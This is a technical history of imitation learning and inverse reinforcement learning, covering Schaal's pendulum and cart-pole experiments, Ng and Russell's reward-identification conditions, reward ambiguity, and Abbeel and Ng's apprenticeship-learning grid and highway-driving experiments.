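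Schaal compared several ways for a learner to use a demonstration. The obvious one is to copy the policy. Another is to estimate a *value function*, $V(x)$, which gives the total future cost of starting in state $x$ and acting as well as possible from there:

$$V(x_t)=\min_u\big[r(x_t,u)+\gamma V(x_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $r$ is the cost of one step and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later costs. A related function, $Q(x,u)$, gives the total cost of taking action $u$ first. The learner can also use the demonstration to train a model of the dynamics.

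His first test was a simulated pendulum with a motor at its hinge. The motor could exert at most 5 newton-meters, while holding the pendulum horizontal required 9.81. It could not hold the pendulum more than about 31° from hanging, so the learner had to pump the pendulum back and forth to swing it upright. A teacher supplied five successful swings. Each learning trial lasted 60 seconds, and Schaal averaged the results over ten learning runs.

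| Learning method | What the demonstrations supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a value function from real trials | Model | No faster than learning from scratch |
| Learning a value function from real trials | Value function | No faster than learning from scratch |
| Learning a value function from real trials | Policy | Pumped properly at once, but learned to balance no sooner |
| The same, plus five imagined trials after each real one | Model | Swung up and balanced well after two or three trials |

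The copied policy gave the learner a good start on the part of the task that the teacher's swings covered best. The demonstrations covered too few states to provide a good value function. The model became useful once the learner could practice with it, because each simulated trial replaced a real one.

The result was different for a simulated cart and pole. This task is almost linear near upright, and a 30-second demonstration was enough to fit a policy that kept the pole up. Starting from that policy, the program reached nearly the best possible controller in about 120 seconds without dropping the pole. The method based on $Q$ could not learn without such an initial policy. With a model fitted to the demonstration, the program could instead compute a good controller before controlling the cart. All these approaches worked on the first trial, so the simulation was little basis for preferring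 one to another.

With the real arm, Schaal had a reason not to copy the demonstrator's actions. He had a person balance a pole in front of the cameras for 30 seconds. The video showed positions and movements but not forces, and it reached the program about 120 milliseconds late. People also use internal memory when they balance a pole, as Bratko's students had said they did. To recover the policy, the program would have had to match each action with the right earlier observations, and it could easily have learned a policy that let the pole fall.

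The model was easier to recover. The same equation describes the pole's motion whoever moves it, so the program did not need the reason for the hand's acceleration. It did need the acceleration that actually occurred, because the arm did not follow commands exactly, so Schaal had the program estimate it from the video. Learning from scratch, the robot needed 10 to 20 trials to balance the pole reliably for more than a minute, but after the 30-second demonstration it needed only one. This worked with many different poles and with demonstrations by various people in the laboratory. In a longer test, the robot balanced a pole for over an hour.

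Schaal's best results therefore came from using the demonstration as data about the pole, so the program did not have to explain the demonstrator's choices. The demonstrator's skill still mattered, because someone who could not balance a pole would have produced little data from near the upright position.

### How close this came to inferring a reward

Atkeson and Schaal's robot had most of the components needed for reward inference. It recorded a demonstrator, learned the dynamics and planned with a reward function. But it did not search for a reward function under which the demonstrator had done at least as well as any alternative.

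Their reward would not reliably pass that test. Suppose the person had swung a little more gently, with every acceleration reduced by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. The effort term would fall by about

$$2\varepsilon\sum_k u_k^\top u_k,$$

while the penalty for leaving the path would grow only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the gentler swing has the lower total cost, even if it no longer gets the pendulum upright. The person's own movement is therefore not the best one under the reward built from it.

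Removing the effort term would make the demonstration optimal, but only because its distance from itself is zero. A recording of someone failing to swing the pendulum up would also be optimal under a reward built from it, and the robot would try to reproduce the failure. Since this kind of reward can make any behavior optimal, it provides no evidence about what the person wanted.

The method solved the problem that had made replay fail. The planner could choose a different hand movement to make the pendulum follow roughly the same path, much as Suc and Bratko's indirect controller reproduced the results of an operator's actions. But the path was specific to one pendulum and one schedule. A stronger robot that found a quicker way to swing the pendulum up would be penalized for every moment it was ahead of the person.

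Schaal's cart-pole simulation suggests how much a reward chosen by the designer can differ from what a demonstrator is doing. He set the weights himself, at 1.25 for the cart's position, 1 for its velocity, 12 for the pole's angle, 0.25 for its angular velocity and 0.01 for the force. The controller that the program ended with reacted much more strongly than the policy fitted to the demonstration:

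| Strength of reaction to | Fitted to the demonstration | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.59 | 5.76 |
| Cart velocity | 1.81 | 11.37 |
| Pole angle | 18.71 | 83.05 |
| Pole angular velocity | 6.67 | 21.92 |

If the fitted policy is accurate, the demonstrator was not minimizing Schaal's cost function. Perhaps they cared more about moving gently or could not react that strongly without losing control. Schaal did not need to know which, because he had already chosen the reward and used the demonstrated policy only as a starting point.

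## The 1998 proposal to infer the reward function

Schaal could write his robot's reward himself. Stuart Russell's proposal was for cases in which nobody has written one.

### Why infer a reward?

In July 1998, Russell proposed inferring the reward function in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper he presented at a conference on the theory of machine learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward, so deriving a reward from a policy is called inverse reinforcement learning.

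Textbooks often introduce reward inference as the better alternative to cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts a clone that learns to turn right at a particular intersection with a program that identifies the key features of the expert's route, and calls the second approach more generalizable. This later comparison does not show that Russell made his 1998 proposal because clones kept failing.

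The recorded motives only partly support that story. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) attributes two reasons to Russell's paper, one of which is that a reward function could serve as a computational model of human or animal behavior, which is hard to specify by hand. This reason has little to do with building a better autopilot. A biologist who infers what a foraging animal is maximizing has a result even if no machine ever imitates the animal.

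Russell's other reason for inferring the reward function is that it transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. Clones have this weakness, but so does every fixed policy, including a perfect one that an engineer computed from equations. Russell could therefore have thought of this reason without seeing a clone fail.

According to other accounts, the 1998 paper also had two practical aims. One was to learn a task from a demonstration. The other was to find how much weight an agent gives to each of several factors when an observer knows only what the factors are.

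Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for the problem two years later. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) names two uses, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding the reward function that a natural system optimizes. They argued for learning rewards instead of policies because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

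*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the fullest argument about trade-offs. A highway driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a preference for one lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Engineers in industry had told them that people usually adjust such functions by hand until the machine behaves properly, and Abbeel and Ng considered this a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning.

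| Reason for inferring a reward | Source |
|---|---|
| Modeling people and animals | Russell in 1998, according to Arora and Doshi; Ng and Russell in 2000 |
| Rewards transfer better than policies | Russell in 1998, according to Arora and Doshi; Ng and Russell in 2000 |
| Learning a skill from an expert | Ng and Russell in 2000, and perhaps Russell in 1998 |
| People cannot write down their trade-offs | Abbeel and Ng in 2004, and perhaps Russell in 1998 |

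Abbeel and Ng listed two cloning projects, Pomerleau's ALVINN and the 1992 flight experiment, as examples of methods that "directly mimic the demonstrator", but in explaining their motives they did not say that either had failed. They criticized only Atkeson and Schaal's method of rewarding the learner for following a demonstrated path, which they said would not work on a highway because the traffic is different each time. They wanted to learn a reward because the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the best definition of a task.

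The failures of the clones made reward inference more attractive, but little evidence suggests that they prompted it. The idea seems to have come from reinforcement learning and from an interest in natural behavior. Researchers in biomechanics had already explained behavior with rewards they constructed by hand. Abbeel and Ng cite Hogan's 1984 work, which explained primates' limb movements by assuming that they minimize jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Inverse reinforcement learning would have a program search for such a reward.

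### The rewards that fit a policy

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, so $R$ is a list of numbers, one per state. For each action $a$, the matrix $P_a$ gives the probabilities of moving between states. As in Schaal's value function, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. To keep the notation short, call the demonstrator's action in every state $a_1$.

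The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students at Seoul National University, goes roughly like this:

1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator's action leads. In matrix form, $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$.
2. The policy is optimal exactly when the demonstrator cannot gain by taking some other action $a$ once and then going back to the policy. This means that $R+\gamma P_{a_1}V \succeq R+\gamma P_aV$, where $\succeq$ means "at least as large in every state".
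3. $R$ and $\gamma$ cancel, which leaves $P_{a_1}V\succeq P_aV$.
4. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0$$

for every other action $a$.

Once the dynamics and the policy are known, $R$ is the only unknown in this condition. Each row is therefore a linear inequality in $R$, and standard software can search for solutions efficiently.

A small grid in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows what such inequalities can reveal. Every white cell has reward $w_0$ and every shaded cell $w_1$, and the discount is 0.9. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when

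$$2.539\,w_0-w_1\ge0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_0\ge0 .$$

Both rewards are therefore zero or negative, and a shaded cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. A detour of two extra cells would give this number. The straight route to the end crosses one shaded cell where the detour crosses three white ones, so after discounting, the detour is worthwhile when $w_1\le(1+0.9^2+0.9^3)\,w_0=2.539\,w_0$.

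GRAIL's target values left out this kind of trade-off. But the policy implies only a minimum for how bad a shaded cell is, because a demonstrator who thought shaded cells a thousand times worse than white ones would take the same detour.

The inequalities also allow $w_0=w_1=0$. More generally, setting $R=0$ satisfies Ng and Russell's condition for any policy, because an agent that gains nothing from any state has no reason to prefer one action to another. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. A program cannot solve this by learning to recognize agents without preferences, because such an agent may happen to behave exactly like one with preferences.

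### Three positions on a road

A car can be at the left edge of a road, in the center or at the right edge. At each step the driver steers left, goes straight or steers right. Steering moves the car one position over, unless a curb stops it. The discount factor is 0.9. In the traces, the driver always stays in the center.

A clone trained on these traces can learn only to go straight when in the center. The traces contain no data for the edges and no other action, so a clone that ends up at an edge may well go straight there too and follow the curb indefinitely.

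For reward inference, we can set the center's reward to 1. This loses nothing, because adding the same number to every state's reward raises the total of every plan by the same amount. Let both edges have reward $r$. A driver who stays in the center earns

$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10 .$$

Moving to an edge and staying there earns $1+0.9\times10r=1+9r$, which is no better than staying put as long as $r\le1$. Moving to an edge and coming straight back gives the same limit on $r$, so any edge reward of at most 1 explains the driver's behavior.

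If the car is at an edge, returning to the center earns $r+0.9\times10=r+9$ and staying earns $10r$, so returning is better whenever $r$ is below 1. The traces contain no recovery examples, yet returning is better under every reward that fits the traces, except $r=1$.

If $r=1$, all three positions are equally good and the car may do anything. This is the zero reward again, with 1 added everywhere.

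The program could draw a conclusion about the edges because it assumed that the driver could have gone there and chose not to. A clone treats the lack of driving at the edges as missing data. The program's conclusion depends on the driver having had a choice. If the driver stayed in the center because the steering was stuck, the traces would contain no information about preferences.

Now suppose the steering is reversed, so that turning the wheel right moves the car left. For a fair comparison, the clone has also been given recovery examples from the old car, so it steers right at the left edge and left at the right edge. In the new car, this keeps it against whichever curb it is next to, and it earns $10r$. A planner with the inferred reward and the new dynamics steers the other way and earns $r+9$. With $r=0$, the clone earns 0 and the planner earns 9.

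The planner succeeds only if it is given the new dynamics or has a chance to learn them. If it plans with the old dynamics, it makes the same mistake as the clone. For this task, a target would work as well as a reward, because a controller like GRAIL could keep "center" as its goal and relearn what the steering does.

A reward matters more when the car cannot reach the target. Suppose roadworks close the center and the two edges have different rewards, $r_L$ and $r_R$. From the traces, the program can infer only that neither is above 1. If the left edge is in the path of oncoming traffic, almost any driver would choose the right, but the program has no basis for that choice. It would need to observe this driver, or someone with the same preferences, driving when the center is closed.

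### Choosing among the rewards

The Gradient describes two rules that Ng and Russell suggested for picking one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations. The first is to choose a reward that makes the demonstrator's actions clearly better than the next-best ones. The second is to favor small rewards, which tends to leave most states with a reward of zero. The program also needs a limit on the size of rewards, because they can always be scaled up to make the difference between actions larger.

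On the three-position road, suppose the driver's full policy is to return to the center from either edge. Let the center have reward $c$ and each edge $e$, all between −1 and 1. In each of the three states, the demonstrator's action beats the next-best one by $0.9(c-e)$. With a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the rewards, the program maximizes

$$2.7\,(c-e)-\lambda\,\big(|c|+2|e|\big).$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Center | Each edge |
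|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | 1 | −1 |
| Between 1.35 and 2.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

With a small penalty, the inferred reward describes a driver who dislikes the edges. With a medium one, it describes a driver who merely likes the center, and with a large one, the reward is zero again. All three rows come from the same driver, whose behavior does not determine $\lambda$, so the researcher has to choose it.

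This may not matter if the program will drive on the same road, since the first two rows lead to the same actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) generalizes this point in a theorem that covers methods like Ng and Russell's and Abbeel and Ng's. If the program observes a policy that uses every optimal action, it can determine the reward up to changes that leave the optimal actions the same. The remaining ambiguity is harmless to a planner working with the original dynamics, but it can cause harm when the dynamics change, and the argument for learning rewards instead of policies depends on that case.

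One reward that fits is little more than a copy of the policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied, so that every action has some chance of occurring. If $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, then all the rewards that produce this policy have the form

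$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]+\nu_t(s),$$

where $\nu$ can be any function that is zero at the end of the task. Each choice of $\nu$ gives another reward that explains the behavior equally well.

The simplest choice is $\nu=0$, which gives $r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)$. This reward is high for actions the demonstrator usually took and low for others. In the car with reversed steering, a planner using this reward would keep turning the wheel the old way and stay against the curb, as the clone does.

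The three-position example avoided this because its reward depended only on where the car was. Restricting the reward this way assumes that drivers care about their position on the road and not about how they turn the wheel. The assumption is sensible, but the person who set up the problem supplied it. Without this or a similar assumption, inferring a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer than copying.

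### Drivers who make mistakes

Ng and Russell's condition also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, and a single lapse can upset it. Suppose the driver on the three-position road drifts to the left edge once and comes straight back. That run earns

$$1+0.9\,r_L+0.9^2\times10=9.1+0.9\,r_L ,$$

which equals the 10 for staying in the center only if $r_L=1$. The program would have to conclude that the driver liked the left edge just as much as the center.

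The usual remedy is to assume that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward for taking that action and behaving optimally afterward. A large $\beta$ describes a demonstrator who rarely makes mistakes, and $\beta=0$ describes one who acts at random.

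Mistakes now provide information. For a driver in the center, going straight has $Q=10$ and drifting left has $Q=9.1+0.9\,r_L$. If the driver drifts left once for every hundred times they go straight, then

$$e^{-0.9\,\beta\,(1-r_L)}=\frac{1}{100}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\,(1-r_L)\approx5.1 .$$

From how often a driver drifts from the center, the program can infer only the product of how careful the driver is and how strongly the driver prefers the center. A careful driver with a slight preference could drift as often as a careless driver with a strong one. To tell them apart, the program needs separate information about how careful the driver is.

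Even a known $\beta$ does not settle everything if the reward may depend on the whole step from one state to the next. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* shows that some ambiguity remains. One source is *potential shaping*, in which every step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$. These extras cancel along the way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

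Different reward functions can produce the same behavior. A bonus for moving toward the center, with a matching penalty for leaving it, could make a driver's reward look completely different without changing how the driver steers, because every plan from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount. Moving reward between the possible results of an action also leaves behavior unchanged, as long as the average stays the same.

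The Gradient reports that Ng and Russell listed imperfect demonstrators as an important problem for future work. The crane volunteers and student pilots from earlier in this history were far from optimal, so the original requirement that demonstrators be optimal would have been too strict for most of the 1990s traces.

### Matching averages instead of actions

Abbeel and Ng found a way to use reward inference without having to find the right reward. They described each state by a list of *features* $\phi(s)$, such as whether the car was in the right lane or had just hit another car, and assumed that the demonstrator's reward was a weighted sum of these, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. They then added up each feature over a run:

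$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so a learner with the same $\mu$ as the demonstrator has the same expected total reward, whatever the weights $w$ are.

Their program works like this:

1. Start with a random policy and calculate its $\mu$.
2. Find weights under which the demonstrator does better than all the policies found so far, by as wide a margin as possible. The weights have a maximum overall size, so the margin cannot grow without limit.
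3. If the margin is no more than a small number $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, calculate its $\mu$, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Whatever weights the demonstrator had, at least one policy on the final list does no more than $\epsilon$ worse than the demonstrator. The designer can look through the policies and pick one. The program can also mix several policies, choosing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average $\mu$ comes close to the demonstrator's.

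Abbeel and Ng stressed that the weights need not be the demonstrator's real ones. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the "reward function" in step 2 as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the program's earlier attempts. The planner then looks for behavior that the classifier would accept as the expert's. On this reading, the method still imitates the long-run results of the demonstrator's actions, though not the actions themselves.

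As a form of imitation, this method has an advantage over ordinary cloning, which measures errors only in the demonstrator's states. The program calculates $\mu(\pi)$ from the states that its own policy would reach, so a policy that drifts off the road and stays there would score badly during training. But the program can do this calculation only if it has a model of the dynamics or can try out its policies.

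### Abbeel and Ng's comparison with copying

Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a 10 percent chance of containing a reward, and they discarded grids with fewer than two rewarded regions. The learner could try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30 percent of the time the action failed and the learner moved at random. The discount factor was 0.99, and the demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

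They varied the number of demonstrations, on a scale that ran up to 100,000, and averaged the results over 20 grids. There were two versions of the reward learner and three ways of copying:

| Method | What it did |
|---|---|
| Reward inference, all features | Learned weights for all 64 regions |
| Reward inference, selected features | Learned weights only for the regions that really had rewards |
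| Mimic the expert | Repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere |
| Majority vote | Took the expert's most common action in the region |
| Random choice by region | Took each action as often as the expert had in the region |

Reward inference needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than the copying methods. It needed fewer still when the regions with rewards were specified in advance. The two methods that chose actions by region did better than mimicry at first but never reached the expert's level, however many demonstrations they had.

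The result is partly due to how much each method had to learn. The mimic had to learn each of the grid's 16,384 cells separately, while the reward learner had to find 64 weights, about six of which were not zero. In this task the reward was a much more succinct description than the policy, as Ng and Russell had argued it would be.

In their grid experiment, Abbeel and Ng gave the reward learner exactly the features that determined the reward, and the demonstrator was optimal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cloning as choosing from a set of policies and reward inference as choosing from a set of rewards. A problem is *well-specified* for a method if the method's set contains something that reproduces the expert's behavior. The grid was well-specified for the reward learner. The two region-based copiers had sets too small to contain the expert's policy. The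 mimic's set contained it but was so large that the mimic needed a huge number of demonstrations.

None of the three copiers resembles a good clone. ALVINN's network and the flight trees could generalize from the states in their traces to similar ones, whereas the mimic chose its moves at random when it was even one cell off a path, even if that path appeared a thousand times in its data. A clone that received its distance and direction from each rewarded region would probably have done much better, but Abbeel and Ng did not test one.

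Unlike the copiers, the reward learner also had the exact dynamics of the grid and a planner that solved it completely. Abbeel and Ng explained that they did not make it learn the dynamics from the demonstrations because they were interested only in how many demonstrations a learner needs. That is a fair question to study, but the experiment therefore measures the combined benefit of an inferred reward and perfect dynamics.

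Their theory also gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough. For $k$ features, an error of at most $\epsilon$ and a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, it is

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The guarantee does not depend on the number of states, so a larger grid with the same 64 regions would not require more demonstrations. But the guarantee is very conservative. With 64 features, a discount of 0.99, a 5 percent chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations, while a few were enough in the experiment.

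### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng's other experiment was closer to the tasks of the 1990s. One of them drove a simulated car along a three-lane highway for two minutes at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic. The program could choose among the three lanes and the strips of ground on either side. Five of its 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

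The driver demonstrated five styles, some of them deliberately terrible. After 30 rounds of inference and planning for each style, a person looked through the resulting policies and picked one. All five reproduced the style they had learned from, as far as an observer could tell. The results for collisions were:

| Style | Driver's share of time in collision | Program's share | Weight on collisions |
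|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, but return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two rows show that a reward can add information to a record of behavior. Both drivers spent 6 percent of the time in collision, but one was aiming at the other cars and the other was ignoring them. The weight on collisions is larger than any of the weights on road position for the driver who was aiming, but only about 1 percent of the weight on the middle lane for the driver who was ignoring traffic.

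The weights do not always match the driver's intentions closely. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the weights for these lanes were nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077 respectively. Abbeel and Ng wrote that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

This experiment didn't include a clone, so it doesn't show that copying would have done worse. Abbeel and Ng also couldn't calculate how much reward the program had lost compared with the driver, because nobody knew the driver's true reward. Arora and Doshi describe this as a general limitation. The most informative measure of success is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward, but researchers can calculate it only when they already know that reward.

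### When the extra work pays off

Unlike a clone, Abbeel and Ng's program needs a planner, which has to solve the whole task again with new weights in each round. This takes little computation for three positions on a road and is feasible for 16,384 cells, but Arora and Doshi warn that the computation required grows disproportionately with the size of the problem.

Researchers have since applied reward inference to much larger problems. Arora and Doshi describe a program that learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for predicting how people travel, cites work by Barnes and colleagues on road networks with hundreds of millions of states. Networks this large require shortcuts, such as compressing the map and planning only a limited distance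 ahead.

The same review recommends cloning for predicting a traveler's next turn or means of transport, as long as conditions stay close to those in the data. It describes reward inference as especially attractive when researchers expect some part of the traveler's reward to stay the same while destinations, roads or restrictions change. This is Russell's transfer argument, and the review states openly that it depends on somebody judging which preferences will stay the same.

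The review also advises against using a clone for *welfare analysis*, which estimates how much better or worse off a change would leave people. A clone might correctly predict that commuters will take a new toll road, but researchers cannot use it to estimate how much time commuters would give up to avoid the toll, because it contains no reward function.
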